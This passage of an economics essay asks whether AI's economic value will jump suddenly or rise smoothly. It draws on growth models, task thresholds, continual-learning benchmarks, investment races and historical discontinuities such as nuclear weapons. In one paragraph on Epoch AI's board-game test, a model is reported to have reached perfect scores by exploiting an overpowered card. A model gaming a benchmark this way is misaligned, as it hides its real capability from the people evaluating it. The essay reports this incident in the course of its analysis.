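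Jones and Tonetti also vary what happens to the last few tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the historical scenario, these futures look almost the same for the next 75 years, so growth statistics would give almost no warning of which one was coming.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this framework but rejects the forecast, expecting growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any such tasks that growth requires, because robots will be able to do general physical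 work. It also points out that the automation data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

That criticism is fair, since a long average can't rule out a break in the trend. But the 30% forecast depends just as much on a guess about robots, and AI's progress at software tasks is only indirect evidence about automating plumbing and nursing.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

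So far we have assumed that every task is essential. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates *bottleneck work*, which growth needs, from *supplementary work*, which it doesn't. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Hospitality and the arts may be supplementary, because the rest of the economy could keep expanding even if the number of waiters stayed the same.

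Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He proves that, under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though they may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. From then on, output grows as fast as computing. So if Restrepo is right, the economy can cross its most important threshold, the automation of all bottleneck work, while people still have jobs.

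Machines and people now add to output separately instead of making each other more productive, and a worker earns at most the cost of the computing that would replace them. Suppose there are 100 workers, each as productive as one unit of computing. With 100 units of computing, the workers produce and earn half the economy's income. With 9,900 units, they earn the same wages, but those wages are only 1% of the economy's income.

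Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take a while, even after someone discovers how to build such AI. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ or more. By those figures, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers. If AI needed as much computing as a brain, a sudden breakthrough would at first add almost nothing to output. These estimates are very rough, and more efficient AI would have a larger immediate effect, but they show how AI's capability could jump years before its economic value does.

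The result also depends on the assumption that every bottleneck can be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes this assumption and finds that if machines can never do one essential physical task, people keep working even with unlimited computing. When computing is limited, people may keep working even if the task can be automated, as long as automating it takes a very large amount of computing.

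### Growth and wages after full automation

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023), concludes that if machines could fully replace people in production, then under almost any standard assumptions, growth would speed up dramatically and labor's share of income would fall toward zero.

Machines could build more machines without waiting for the human population to grow. Suppose each machine produces 0.3 machines' worth of goods a year, half of that output goes into building new machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The number of machines then grows by 10% a year without any new technology. If each machine's output doubled, growth would rise to 25% a year.

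Land and natural resources would slow growth after full automation, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5%. If it is 5%, and machines and workers together earn the other 95%, technology that improves by 1% a year eventually produces growth of about 20% a year after full automation. Without full automation, when capital earns about a third of income, the same technology produces growth of 1.5% a year. These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else. If land were harder to replace than that, it would eventually become the bottleneck.

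Wages are harder to predict. As in Growiec's model, adding machines leaves wages unchanged if the machines are perfect substitutes for people and raises wages if they are imperfect substitutes. But wages can also fall, because investors may put money into robots instead of the equipment that makes workers productive.

Trammell and Korinek also describe how an economy could reach full automation without any improvement in AI. Suppose a robot can already do everything a worker does, but costs too much. As the economy accumulates other equipment, workers become more productive and their wages rise, until the robot is worth buying. In their example, if capital earns a third of income, this happens once the equipment per worker is worth half the price of a robot. The robot becomes more valuable because the economy around it has changed, as it would if the bookkeeper's wage doubled.

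Rapid growth may not require machines to do everything. If machines could do all the work of building more machines, they could multiply quickly while people kept many jobs in consumer services. In the special case where the elasticity in consumer industries is exactly one, labor's share of income wouldn't fall.

### How firm the limits are

#### Estimating the elasticity

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to economists' view that bottlenecks are serious constraints. How strong those bottlenecks are depends on *σ*, which nobody has measured directly for all the tasks in an economy.

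Jones and Tonetti infer *σ* from studies of how easily capital replaces labor. Those studies mostly give values below one, and a review of many of them puts the average at 0.3. The measured figure should be an upper limit on *σ*, because it includes firms switching tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even as computing power grew enormously. This decline is what one would expect if *σ* is below one, since abundant computing would then make up a smaller part of the economy's costs.

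That evidence makes a value below one plausible for the recent past but doesn't give a precise number. According to Bayesian Investor, the January slides used 0.5, the March draft 0.3, and a later draft 0.2. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which replacing half of all economic inputs raises output by just 19%. The stay-put formula gives that 19% gain when the value is 0.2, but output would double if the value were 0.5.

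Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set *σ* at 0.5, based on an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates range from below one to above one. An estimate for three broad groups may also be a poor guide to thousands of narrower tasks.

The value of *σ* makes little difference when the changes are small. In one scenario for 2030, AI does 12% of the work that people did before and makes it about 36% cheaper. Labor accounts for 60% of costs, so productivity rises by about 3%, whichever value is used. The dispute matters mainly for forecasts in which AI does most of the economy's work, and we have no past experience of that on which to base estimates.

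#### Working around scarce tasks

The formula treats the list of tasks as fixed, but firms and customers can change what they need. Demirer and colleagues model firms that respond to AI by regrouping the steps of their work into different jobs. A school short of teachers might teach lessons through software and employ a few adults to keep order. This would be a different service from a traditional class, but it could meet much of the same need.

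Restrepo makes a similar argument about therapy. People may prefer a human therapist, but an AI that knows them well and is available at any hour might make up for the missing human contact. The more such alternatives people accept, the less an unautomated task can limit economic gains. Alternatives take time to develop and get used to, so *σ* is probably higher over decades than over a few years.

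Some shortages are harder to avoid. Conversable Economist notes that AI can't create land or natural resources and that organizations and politics may be slow to adapt. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity, *σ*, stops mattering once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labor. It would stop mattering for the demand for workers, but a shortage of energy would still limit output, and *σ* would still determine how much. Energy use does have a lot of room to grow, since Trammell and Korinek calculate that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface.

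#### New work for people

Full automation could also keep being delayed if new tasks for people appear as machines take over the old ones. Korinek and colleagues represent this as a ratio of new human tasks to automated ones. If AI automates 20% of human tasks and the ratio is one half, people lose a net 10% of their tasks. If the ratio is one, they have no net loss.

Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out of their model because, in their formula, adding an essential task adds a potential bottleneck and can lower output. They treat an invention such as the tractor as a better way to till soil, not as a new task. This keeps the model simple, but it rules out by assumption one of the main reasons people might always have work.

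Old ways of doing things can also survive after better ones largely replace them. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses and sailboats hasn't approached zero, even though engines do almost all the work they used to do. They cite Korinek's suggestion that people may likewise remain in demand for childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI.

Most of these wouldn't hold back the rest of the economy, because making steel doesn't depend on football matches or church services. Oversight might, because if people insisted on approving every important decision an AI made, the amount of checking would grow with the economy, and AI that could do everything else would still have to wait for human approval.

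## Whether human level is one threshold or many

In the human-competition argument, human ability is a single threshold, which implies that many jobs will become automatable at about the same time. An economy-wide jump in value requires this. AI Impacts replied that there is no single threshold. People in the same job differ in skill, so a machine can beat the worst bookkeeper and still be far behind the best. The machine's advantage also varies by task, so it might match invoices much better than a particular bookkeeper but handle an angry client much worse.

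AI Impacts allowed for an exception when an employer has to choose between the person and the machine. A small firm with one bookkeeper faces that choice, but a larger employer can often have the machine handle invoices and a person handle clients. The group would also reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some mental ability that matters almost everywhere.

### How wide the human range is

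A wide range of human skill can look like a single threshold if AI crosses it quickly enough. Chess skill, for example, varies widely among people. A club player rated 1,500 would expect to score about one point in 2,400 games against Garry Kasparov at his peak rating of 2,851. A program that gains 50 rating points a year would take 27 years to get from the club player's level to Kasparov's, while one that gains 500 a year would take less than three.

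The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that a disproportionate share of the value in office work comes from the very best people, so comparing AI with a typical worker exaggerates AI's value. Suppose nine researchers each produce one useful result a year and a tenth researcher produces 91. AI that can replace only the first nine covers 9% of the output. Patel thinks AI's impact "might be quite explosive" when it matches the best people. Such a concentration of value is plausible in research but much less so in bookkeeping, where even the best clerk doesn't produce as much as 91 ordinary ones.

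### Uneven skills

A related argument is that most jobs require several abilities, and a machine that replaces a person has to be good enough at all of them. By the time its weakest ability is adequate, others may be far beyond human level. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars. When they are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may already be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Cycling could then suddenly become safer, even though the cars had been getting better at spotting bicycles for years. AI that could replace people in many jobs might bring similarly sudden gains from many skills at once.

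AI Impacts answered that people can usually use a machine's strongest skills before the machine can replace them. Drivers already navigate by computer, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. This has become partly true of the bicycle example too, since carmakers sell braking systems that detect cyclists while a person drives.

But people can't use every skill that a machine has. If a computer reacts very quickly but can't drive safely, the person at the wheel can't use its speed. Similarly, a bookkeeper can use an AI's knowledge of tax rules, but the AI can't close the books in a minute if the bookkeeper still has to call a client.

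AI Impacts also pointed out that one kind of process often replaces another, so if uneven skills regularly caused large jumps, history should contain more such jumps. This is good evidence about ordinary technologies but weaker evidence about software that works hundreds of times as fast as the person it waits for, because few earlier machines had as much ability that people couldn't use.

### Adding up the jobs

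Let *wᵢ* be what it is worth to automate job *i* completely, and let *θᵢ* be the capability this requires. The total value of AI is then

*V(C) = the sum of wᵢ over all jobs with θᵢ ≤ C*

If the thresholds are far apart, *V* rises in many small steps that look like a smooth curve, but if they are in the same place, it rises in one large step.

Suppose ten jobs are each worth $10 billion a year, and AI capability starts at zero and rises by one point a year. In the first case, the jobs have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. In the second, every threshold is 10. In the third, the thresholds are the same as in the first, but all except the easiest two jobs also require the same extra skill, which AI acquires when its capability reaches 8.

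| Capability | Separate thresholds | One threshold | Common skill needed for eight jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| 4 | $40 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| 7 | $70 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| 8 | $80 billion | $0 | $80 billion |
| 9 | $90 billion | $0 | $90 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |

When a job requires a common skill, its threshold is the higher of two numbers:

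*θᵢ = max(aᵢ, b)*

Here *aᵢ* is the capability the job would need apart from the common skill, and *b* is the capability at which AI acquires that skill. In the mixed case, value jumps by $60 billion in the eighth year. At the average rate of the previous seven years, that increase would have taken 21 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is 20 years.

The size of this jump depends on how late the common skill arrives. If AI had acquired it at 4 instead of 8, value would have risen by only $20 billion that year, a discontinuity of two years. A missing skill causes a large jump only if AI's other abilities keep improving in the meantime, because the jump consists of value that would otherwise have arrived earlier.

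The formula exaggerates jumps by counting a partly automated job as worth nothing. It also holds the value of each job fixed, although bottlenecks can make the last jobs automated worth more than the first. Still, it shows why an economy-wide jump probably needs a common cause, since automating even one large occupation produces only a small jump.

### An estimate of the spread

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how far apart the thresholds are. He asked how much harder it would be to build AI that could do all cognitive tasks than AI that could do 20% of them, weighted by economic value in 2020. He measured difficulty in *effective compute*, which is the computing used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the software. If better software makes training ten times as efficient, effective compute rises tenfold.

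Davidson's best guess was that going from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. The 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% could come from a single success such as self-driving cars, and that AI able to do 50% might already be transforming the world. AI that could do 20% could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if everyone who could profit from it used it.

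He then estimated how long AI developers would take to cross this gap:

| Estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple model, without AI's help in research | 8 |
| Fuller model, without AI's help | 12 |
| Fuller model, with AI's help | 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied assumptions | 3 |

The median was lower partly because AI research might be easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson widened that range to between 0.3 and 20 years to allow for things the model left out, but kept the median of three years.

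In this model, the thresholds are far apart, but AI passes them quickly, in large part because AI helps to improve its successors and so capability rises fast. To someone watching only the economy, the change might seem sudden even if every job had a different threshold.

These dates describe when AI *could readily* automate the tasks. Davidson defined this to mean that organizations would profit from making the necessary changes, that they could make them within a year if they prioritized them, and that there were enough computers to run the AI. The main model leaves out delays between developing AI and using it, so actual automation could come later.

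The forecast is also weak evidence about whether jobs have a common threshold, because the size of the gap is an input. Davidson based the gap's size on limited evidence from biology and machine learning, and he assumed that capability improves continuously with research.

His model also doesn't treat training data as a separate constraint, an omission that looks more serious now. In his December 2025 essay, Patel describes companies that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If each group of tasks needs its own expensive data, the order in which AI masters jobs depends partly on which groups developers choose to pay for. That would tend to spread the thresholds out, even if more computing improved every skill.

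### Learning on the job

#### Patel's argument for a common threshold

Learning from experience is the strongest candidate for a skill that most office jobs require. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than 100 hours building AI tools for his podcast. He found the models mediocre at simple tasks such as making transcripts more readable. They could improve during a session if he corrected them, but they lost what they had learned when the session ended. His human editors kept noticing small things and getting better, so he continued to pay people for the work.

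He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes. No student will play well on the first try, however good the notes are.

Patel expected that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even though AI could do many of the tasks. He forecast a "huge discontinuity" once models could learn on the job. Many jobs would become automatable together, and copies of a model could combine what they learned. A model with copies in every occupation could in effect learn every job, while a person has to learn one at a time.

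Patel's later essay uses cost to explain why learning on the job could let AI take on so many tasks at once. A biologist told an AI researcher that her work included deciding whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. The researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. But Patel points out that it isn't worth building a separate training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the laboratory's next small task. An AI that could learn on the job would avoid that cost for all such tasks.

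#### Why early versions might smooth the jump

In the same 2025 essay where he forecast a discontinuity, Patel also expected developers to release a "broken early version" of this learning ability long before AI could learn like a person. He gave even odds that AI would match human learning in any white-collar job by 2032. Value could still jump by a large amount, but only if the early versions are worth little or improve abruptly.

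Suppose a new employee starts at 60% of full quality and closes a fifth of the remaining gap each month. Over three years, the employee's quality averages 94%. An AI that starts at the same level and never learns stays at 60%. An AI that closes 2% of the remaining gap each month averages 71%, and one that closes 5% averages 81%. So in this example, an AI that learns a quarter as fast as the employee gets more than 60% of the employee's gain in average quality.

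This makes a smooth rise in value more likely, though that depends on the employer. An employer who insists on an average of 90% would reject even an AI that closed 10% of the gap each month, because it would average 89%. Jobs also differ in how much learning they require. A proofreader may need to learn only a publisher's house style, while an executive assistant may need years of knowledge about one person's habits and contacts.

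Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's essay but doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most useful work. In mid-2025, he thought general confusion held AI agents back more often. He suggested that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something goes well or badly and adjusting, and that developers could train AI in a similar way. AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, but it was improving at both. If he is right, *b* is not a single missing ability that arrives all at once.

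Greenblatt thought the change could be sudden in one case, if AI learned as much from each experience as the best people do while using no more computing than a human brain. It would then quickly become far more capable than any person, because training runs would soon use thousands of times as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime. He thought AI would more likely compensate for slow learning with huge amounts of practice, and would fully automate AI research before it could match the best human learners.

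AI company leaders also disagreed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, saw the problem as a major bottleneck, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more optimistic.

#### How Patel's view changed

By December 2025, Patel was describing a much more gradual path. He wrote that solving what researchers call continual learning "won't be a singular one-and-done achievement". He compared it to models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which was already impressive in GPT-3 in 2020 and has kept improving. He expected developers to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He expected rivals to soon copy the first company to make progress, so he didn't think it would get a runaway lead.

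He also expected that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, yet be unable to automate all knowledge work because AI would lack other abilities. This weakens the argument for a single threshold. He admits that researchers once thought general understanding or reasoning would be enough, and that models acquired those abilities but still could not replace most workers. Learning could turn out to be another partial obstacle. If jobs require several common skills and AI acquires them at different times, a job becomes fully automatable only when AI acquires the last skill the job needs, and that skill may differ between jobs.

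In August 2026, Patel returned to the subject in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast. He still thought AI couldn't do whole jobs as well as people if it had to rely on written notes from one session to the next. But he now expected learning from real work to give the leading companies a growing advantage, since the model with the most users would get the most experience. Customers would also find it hard to switch, because changing models would be like replacing an employee who had spent months learning the business.

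That essay gives a reason why different customers might cross the threshold at different times. AI chips work most efficiently when they process thousands of requests with the same *weights*, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A large company could generate enough requests to run its own version of a model cheaply. By Patel's estimate, an individual with a personal version might need over 100 times as much computing for each request. If learning requires separate weights for each customer, it could be worth buying for a bank years before it is for the small firm with one bookkeeper.

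### How well AI learned by late 2026

Many tests of AI can't show whether it learns from experience, because a more capable model may do well without learning anything. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by running each system with and without its earlier experience. In one test, the system answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels. It could save effort on later questions by remembering how the database worked, but some of the tables and formats changed halfway through.

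They measured learning as a share of the possible improvement:

*gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)*

The best average gain across six kinds of work was 25.4%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the record of its earlier work left in view. None of the special memory systems did better. The same model learned clearly when it predicted sales or tracked radio channels, but hardly at all when it played poker, worked on a codebase or interpreted medical studies. This is evidence against a single threshold, because AI seems to be gaining the ability to learn in some kinds of work well before others.

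The research organization Epoch AI tested whether models learn from experience, using a complicated and fairly obscure board game with 21 objectives. It compared models that played ten times with models that played only twice, and counted only each model's last two attempts. In July, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign of improvement. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* (2026) reports that the benefit of the extra practice was near zero or negative in July, but that by October it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, and two or three for other leading models.

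Since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, leading models have performed better on average than the median person in Epoch AI's human trial. But a high score doesn't prove that a model has learned. Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. According to an outside audit, the test's design might also prevent models from showing how well they can learn, so the measured gains from practice may be too low.

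*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to real work. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each a series of five assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could retry after a failure with feedback. Across 17 systems, retrying with feedback raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

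These results don't clearly show learning. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would get almost the same results, passing 46% of all assignments and completing 24% of the tasks. The assignments get harder, so learning may have helped the system keep up, but confirming that would require a comparison run without earlier experience.

In all three tests, the models learned by keeping notes or other records, while their weights stayed fixed. So the results don't rule out a larger jump if developers find a good way to update the weights during use. The methods they have tried so far involve trade-offs. For example, training a model to imitate a better-informed one adds knowledge steadily, but the trained model has trouble replacing outdated facts.

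The record is also short. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks for learning across tasks, all from 2025 or 2026. Without a longer trend, AI Impacts' method can't be used to determine whether the improvement between July and October was a discontinuity or ordinary progress.

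## How investment and adoption costs change the size of the jump

In the examples so far, capability improves at a pace that doesn't depend on what people expect to gain from it. But companies that see a large payoff ahead will spend heavily to reach it sooner, which tends to shrink the jump in value. Customers may also put off buying today's systems if better ones are coming, which tends to enlarge the jump.

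### The gun example

AI Impacts illustrates the effect of investment with guns. Suppose today's guns fire bullets at 100 meters a second, and a gun becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 meters a second, but speed otherwise matters little. Buyers would pay up to a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so makers would want to develop it even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce.

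If a fast gun costs 98 times as much as an ordinary one, an army that buys it gets about 2% more for its money, even though the speed of the best gun has risen fivefold, perhaps in a single step. In the boat argument, steady technical progress led to a jump in value, whereas here a threshold that everyone can see causes a jump in capability, and the cost of that jump uses up most of the gain in value.

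The jump in capability isn't certain either. If makers first have to build progressively faster prototypes that fire at 200, 300 and 400 meters a second, speed will rise steeply instead of jumping. AI Impacts also says the argument is theoretical and that it doesn't know how well the evidence supports the argument.

### Who gets the gain

Whether value jumps depends partly on whose value we mean. *Gross value* is what a product is worth to its users, before subtracting the price. The users' *surplus* is gross value minus the price, and the maker's *profit* is the price minus the maker's costs, including a share of development. *Net value* is surplus plus profit.

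For the small firm with one bookkeeper, software that did most of the work saved $9,000 a year, and software that did all of it saved $49,000. With some invented prices and costs, the yearly figures per customer might be:

| Software | Gross value | Cost | Price | Users' surplus | Profit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete version | $9,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
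| Complete, after an expensive race | $49,000 | $44,000 | $45,500 | $3,500 | $1,500 | $5,000 |
| Complete, cheap to develop, one seller | $49,000 | $6,000 | $45,000 | $4,000 | $39,000 | $43,000 |
| Complete, cheap to develop, many sellers | $49,000 | $6,000 | $7,000 | $42,000 | $1,000 | $43,000 |

The complete version always has $40,000 more gross value than the incomplete one. If companies spend heavily in a race to develop it, net value rises by only $1,000. If development is cheap, net value rises by $39,000, but when there are many sellers, customers get nearly all of that gain. So low profits at AI companies wouldn't prove that AI is worth little.

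Software complicates this because a company pays for development only once. After it has recovered that cost, serving a customer for another year might cost $6,000 instead of $44,000, so net value jumps after all. The gain is small when measured over the whole project, but annual figures show years of heavy spending followed by a jump. The gun example avoids this complication because every fast gun stays expensive to produce.

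### When investment flattens the jump

Suppose that software that can do a whole job would earn its developer $10 billion in total. Developing it today would cost $20 billion, and that cost falls by 20% a year as computers and methods improve. If several companies expect these earnings, none can wait long once the cost drops below $10 billion, because a rival would develop the software first. One of them develops it in year four for $8.2 billion and gains just $1.8 billion.

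| Situation | Year of development | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies race for the prize | 4 | $8.2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| One company has no rivals | 9 | $2.7 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Nobody notices the prize until year 10 | 10 | $2.1 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Nobody can raise more than $2 billion | 11 | $1.7 billion | $8.3 billion |

The company without rivals waits because the project keeps getting cheaper. If it can earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, the best time to start is around year nine.

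So investment flattens the jump only if companies foresee the threshold, can raise the money, have rivals, and can speed up progress by spending more. If progress depends on an idea that somebody will have by luck, spending $8 billion may not bring it any sooner, and the gain could come at almost no cost.

Competition can also weaken the flattening. Companies racing to develop a product use up its value in advance, but if rivals can copy it afterward, they drive down the price. A company that expects to be copied won't expect to earn $10 billion, so it will spend less, and customers will get a jump in surplus. The flattening is strongest when many companies compete to be first and the winner can keep the profits, for example through a patent or a secret.

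Christiano argued that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI able to merely transform the world, and made enormous profits for those six months. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes no sharp thresholds in the technology, in intelligence or in the environment. He also suggested that the slightly worse AI might not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a board to invest $100 million. In the table's terms, he thought companies might not notice the prize until late.

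### Nuclear weapons

The best historical example of a leap in capability without a clear leap in value for money is the atomic bomb. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how explosives went from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times its power in 1945. But power per dollar looks very different. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives these rough estimates, mostly in 2014 dollars:

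| Explosive | Cost of the energy in a ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One more atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| Average atomic bomb by 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Planned US nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The early atomic bombs were no cheaper than TNT, even excluding the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that developed them. The large saving came later, as it would for the software company that had paid off its development costs.

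These figures are weak evidence about value. The prices for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, also points out that one plane can deliver a nuclear weapon, while the same amount of TNT needs many planes and crews, which cost much more than the bombs. Destruction per dollar may therefore have jumped even though energy per dollar didn't. Neither measure includes the value of being the only country with such a weapon.

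The case also fits the gun argument less well than it first seems to. Grace considered the explanation that people take up each project as soon as it becomes a reasonable deal, so nothing is ever suddenly a bargain. That would require people to have been weighing up the investment and waiting for the price to fall. Nobody was doing that for nuclear weapons, because even physicists generally thought they were impossible until a few years before 1945.

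The war may better explain why the bomb cost so much. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that the bomb could have been much cheaper, but the United States kept spending more to get it sooner until the cost advantage was gone. About half of the Manhattan Project's budget went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, and other countries' later projects cost far less. If that is right, a race did use up the gain, though it began only when the payoff was already enormous.

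Physics probably explains most of the leap in power. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, which makes a weak first version difficult to build. The AI Impacts blog post *observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that uranium and plutonium were too scarce to use in test devices that would have been useless as weapons. The laser had at least as large a physical advantage over other light sources, but experiments were cheap, and the first laser wasn't very useful. AI is more like the laser in this respect, because developers test and sell a long series of imperfect models.

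### Other jumps in history

AI Impacts gathered possible discontinuities from its own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, for which it offered rewards. It then chose measures of progress for which it could find historical data. Its 21 case studies found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, which came from 63 events, including the ten that produced large, robust ones.

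The 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends measured roughly what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, and together they had only two discontinuities, neither of them large. This fits the idea that people work harder at the things they care about most and so leave fewer sudden gains for later, but it only mildly supports that idea because there are so few measures of value after costs.

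Grace doesn't count how many of the ten events were caused by a sudden payoff, but a few look like candidates. One is the jump in the transatlantic speed record, which planes couldn't compete for until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships. When a plane made the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. A newspaper's large cash prize had attracted several teams, but most of the jump in speed came from earlier progress that couldn't count until planes had the range, much like the skills of an AI that still lacks one ability a job requires.

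Early intercontinental missiles crossed a similar threshold. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to be much faster than any plane. Grace notes that someone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

In other cases, demand may have changed more than technology. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace guesses that such a gun had been possible for some time but wasn't worth building until Germany wanted to frighten the people of Paris. Grace also suggests that New York's George Washington Bridge may have had an exceptionally long span because so many people wanted to cross there.

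Investors can also be wrong about the payoff. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Investors can be too timid as well. The first transatlantic telegraph cable showed that the idea worked before it failed in 1858, but the second took another eight years, mostly for lack of support.

### AI investment in 2025 and 2026

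Companies are investing in AI before it can do whole jobs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole of 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times the level of two years ago, and that investors are watching for signs of a return.

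This looks like a race between rivals who expect a large payoff. In 2018, Christiano predicted that people would see AGI coming and invest heavily, and that has happened. But the figures don't show that companies are paying for full automation in particular. The companies also need data centers for existing customers, and some of the spending, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, is unrelated to AI.

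The spending is also small compared with the largest payoff people have in mind. In the December 2025 essay, Patel puts the wages of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the figure is $20 trillion, the four companies' investment in 2026 is less than 4% of that. If the companies were confident of soon collecting even a tenth of those wages, or $2 trillion a year, spending several times as much would make sense.

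The companies may doubt that full automation is close, expect competition to pass most of the gain to customers, or be unable to spend faster. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. In any of these cases, investment would have used up only a small part of the gain before the threshold was reached, so I would expect the effect described in the gun argument to shrink a jump in AI's value rather than remove it.

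Spending also can't keep growing this fast. If it kept nearly tripling every two years, the four companies would spend about $6 trillion in 2030, around a fifth of current US output. If rising investment has been driving AI's progress, capability may improve more slowly once that growth ends, and AI would then take longer to reach any remaining thresholds.

### The drop-in remote worker

Customers also have to spend money to adopt AI. A firm that buys an AI system may need to reorganize its records, connect the system to its other software and change who does what. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that these costs could produce a jump in value even if AI improves steadily.

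He compared the models of the time to a smart employee who had started work five minutes earlier and knew nothing about the company. He expected developers to give them that background knowledge, let them work on a problem for the equivalent of weeks or months, and teach them to use a computer as a person does. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company like a new employee, messages colleagues and finishes large projects by itself.

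Aschenbrenner wrote that weaker models need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work to fit them into a business, and that the drop-in worker would need far less. If firms take longer to do that work than developers take to build the drop-in worker, they will still be getting little out of the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrives. So he concluded that the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

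Christiano answered a general version of this argument in 2018. He agreed that current AI is slow to deploy and that powerful AI will be fast, but he expected AI in between to take an intermediate length of time. An invented example shows how much these intermediate systems matter. An assistant that would be worth $20 billion a year if every firm used it takes eight years to spread. A drop-in worker worth $100 billion a year arrives at the end of year four and spreads in one year. The second column adds an intermediate system worth $60 billion a year, which arrives at the end of year two and takes four years to spread.

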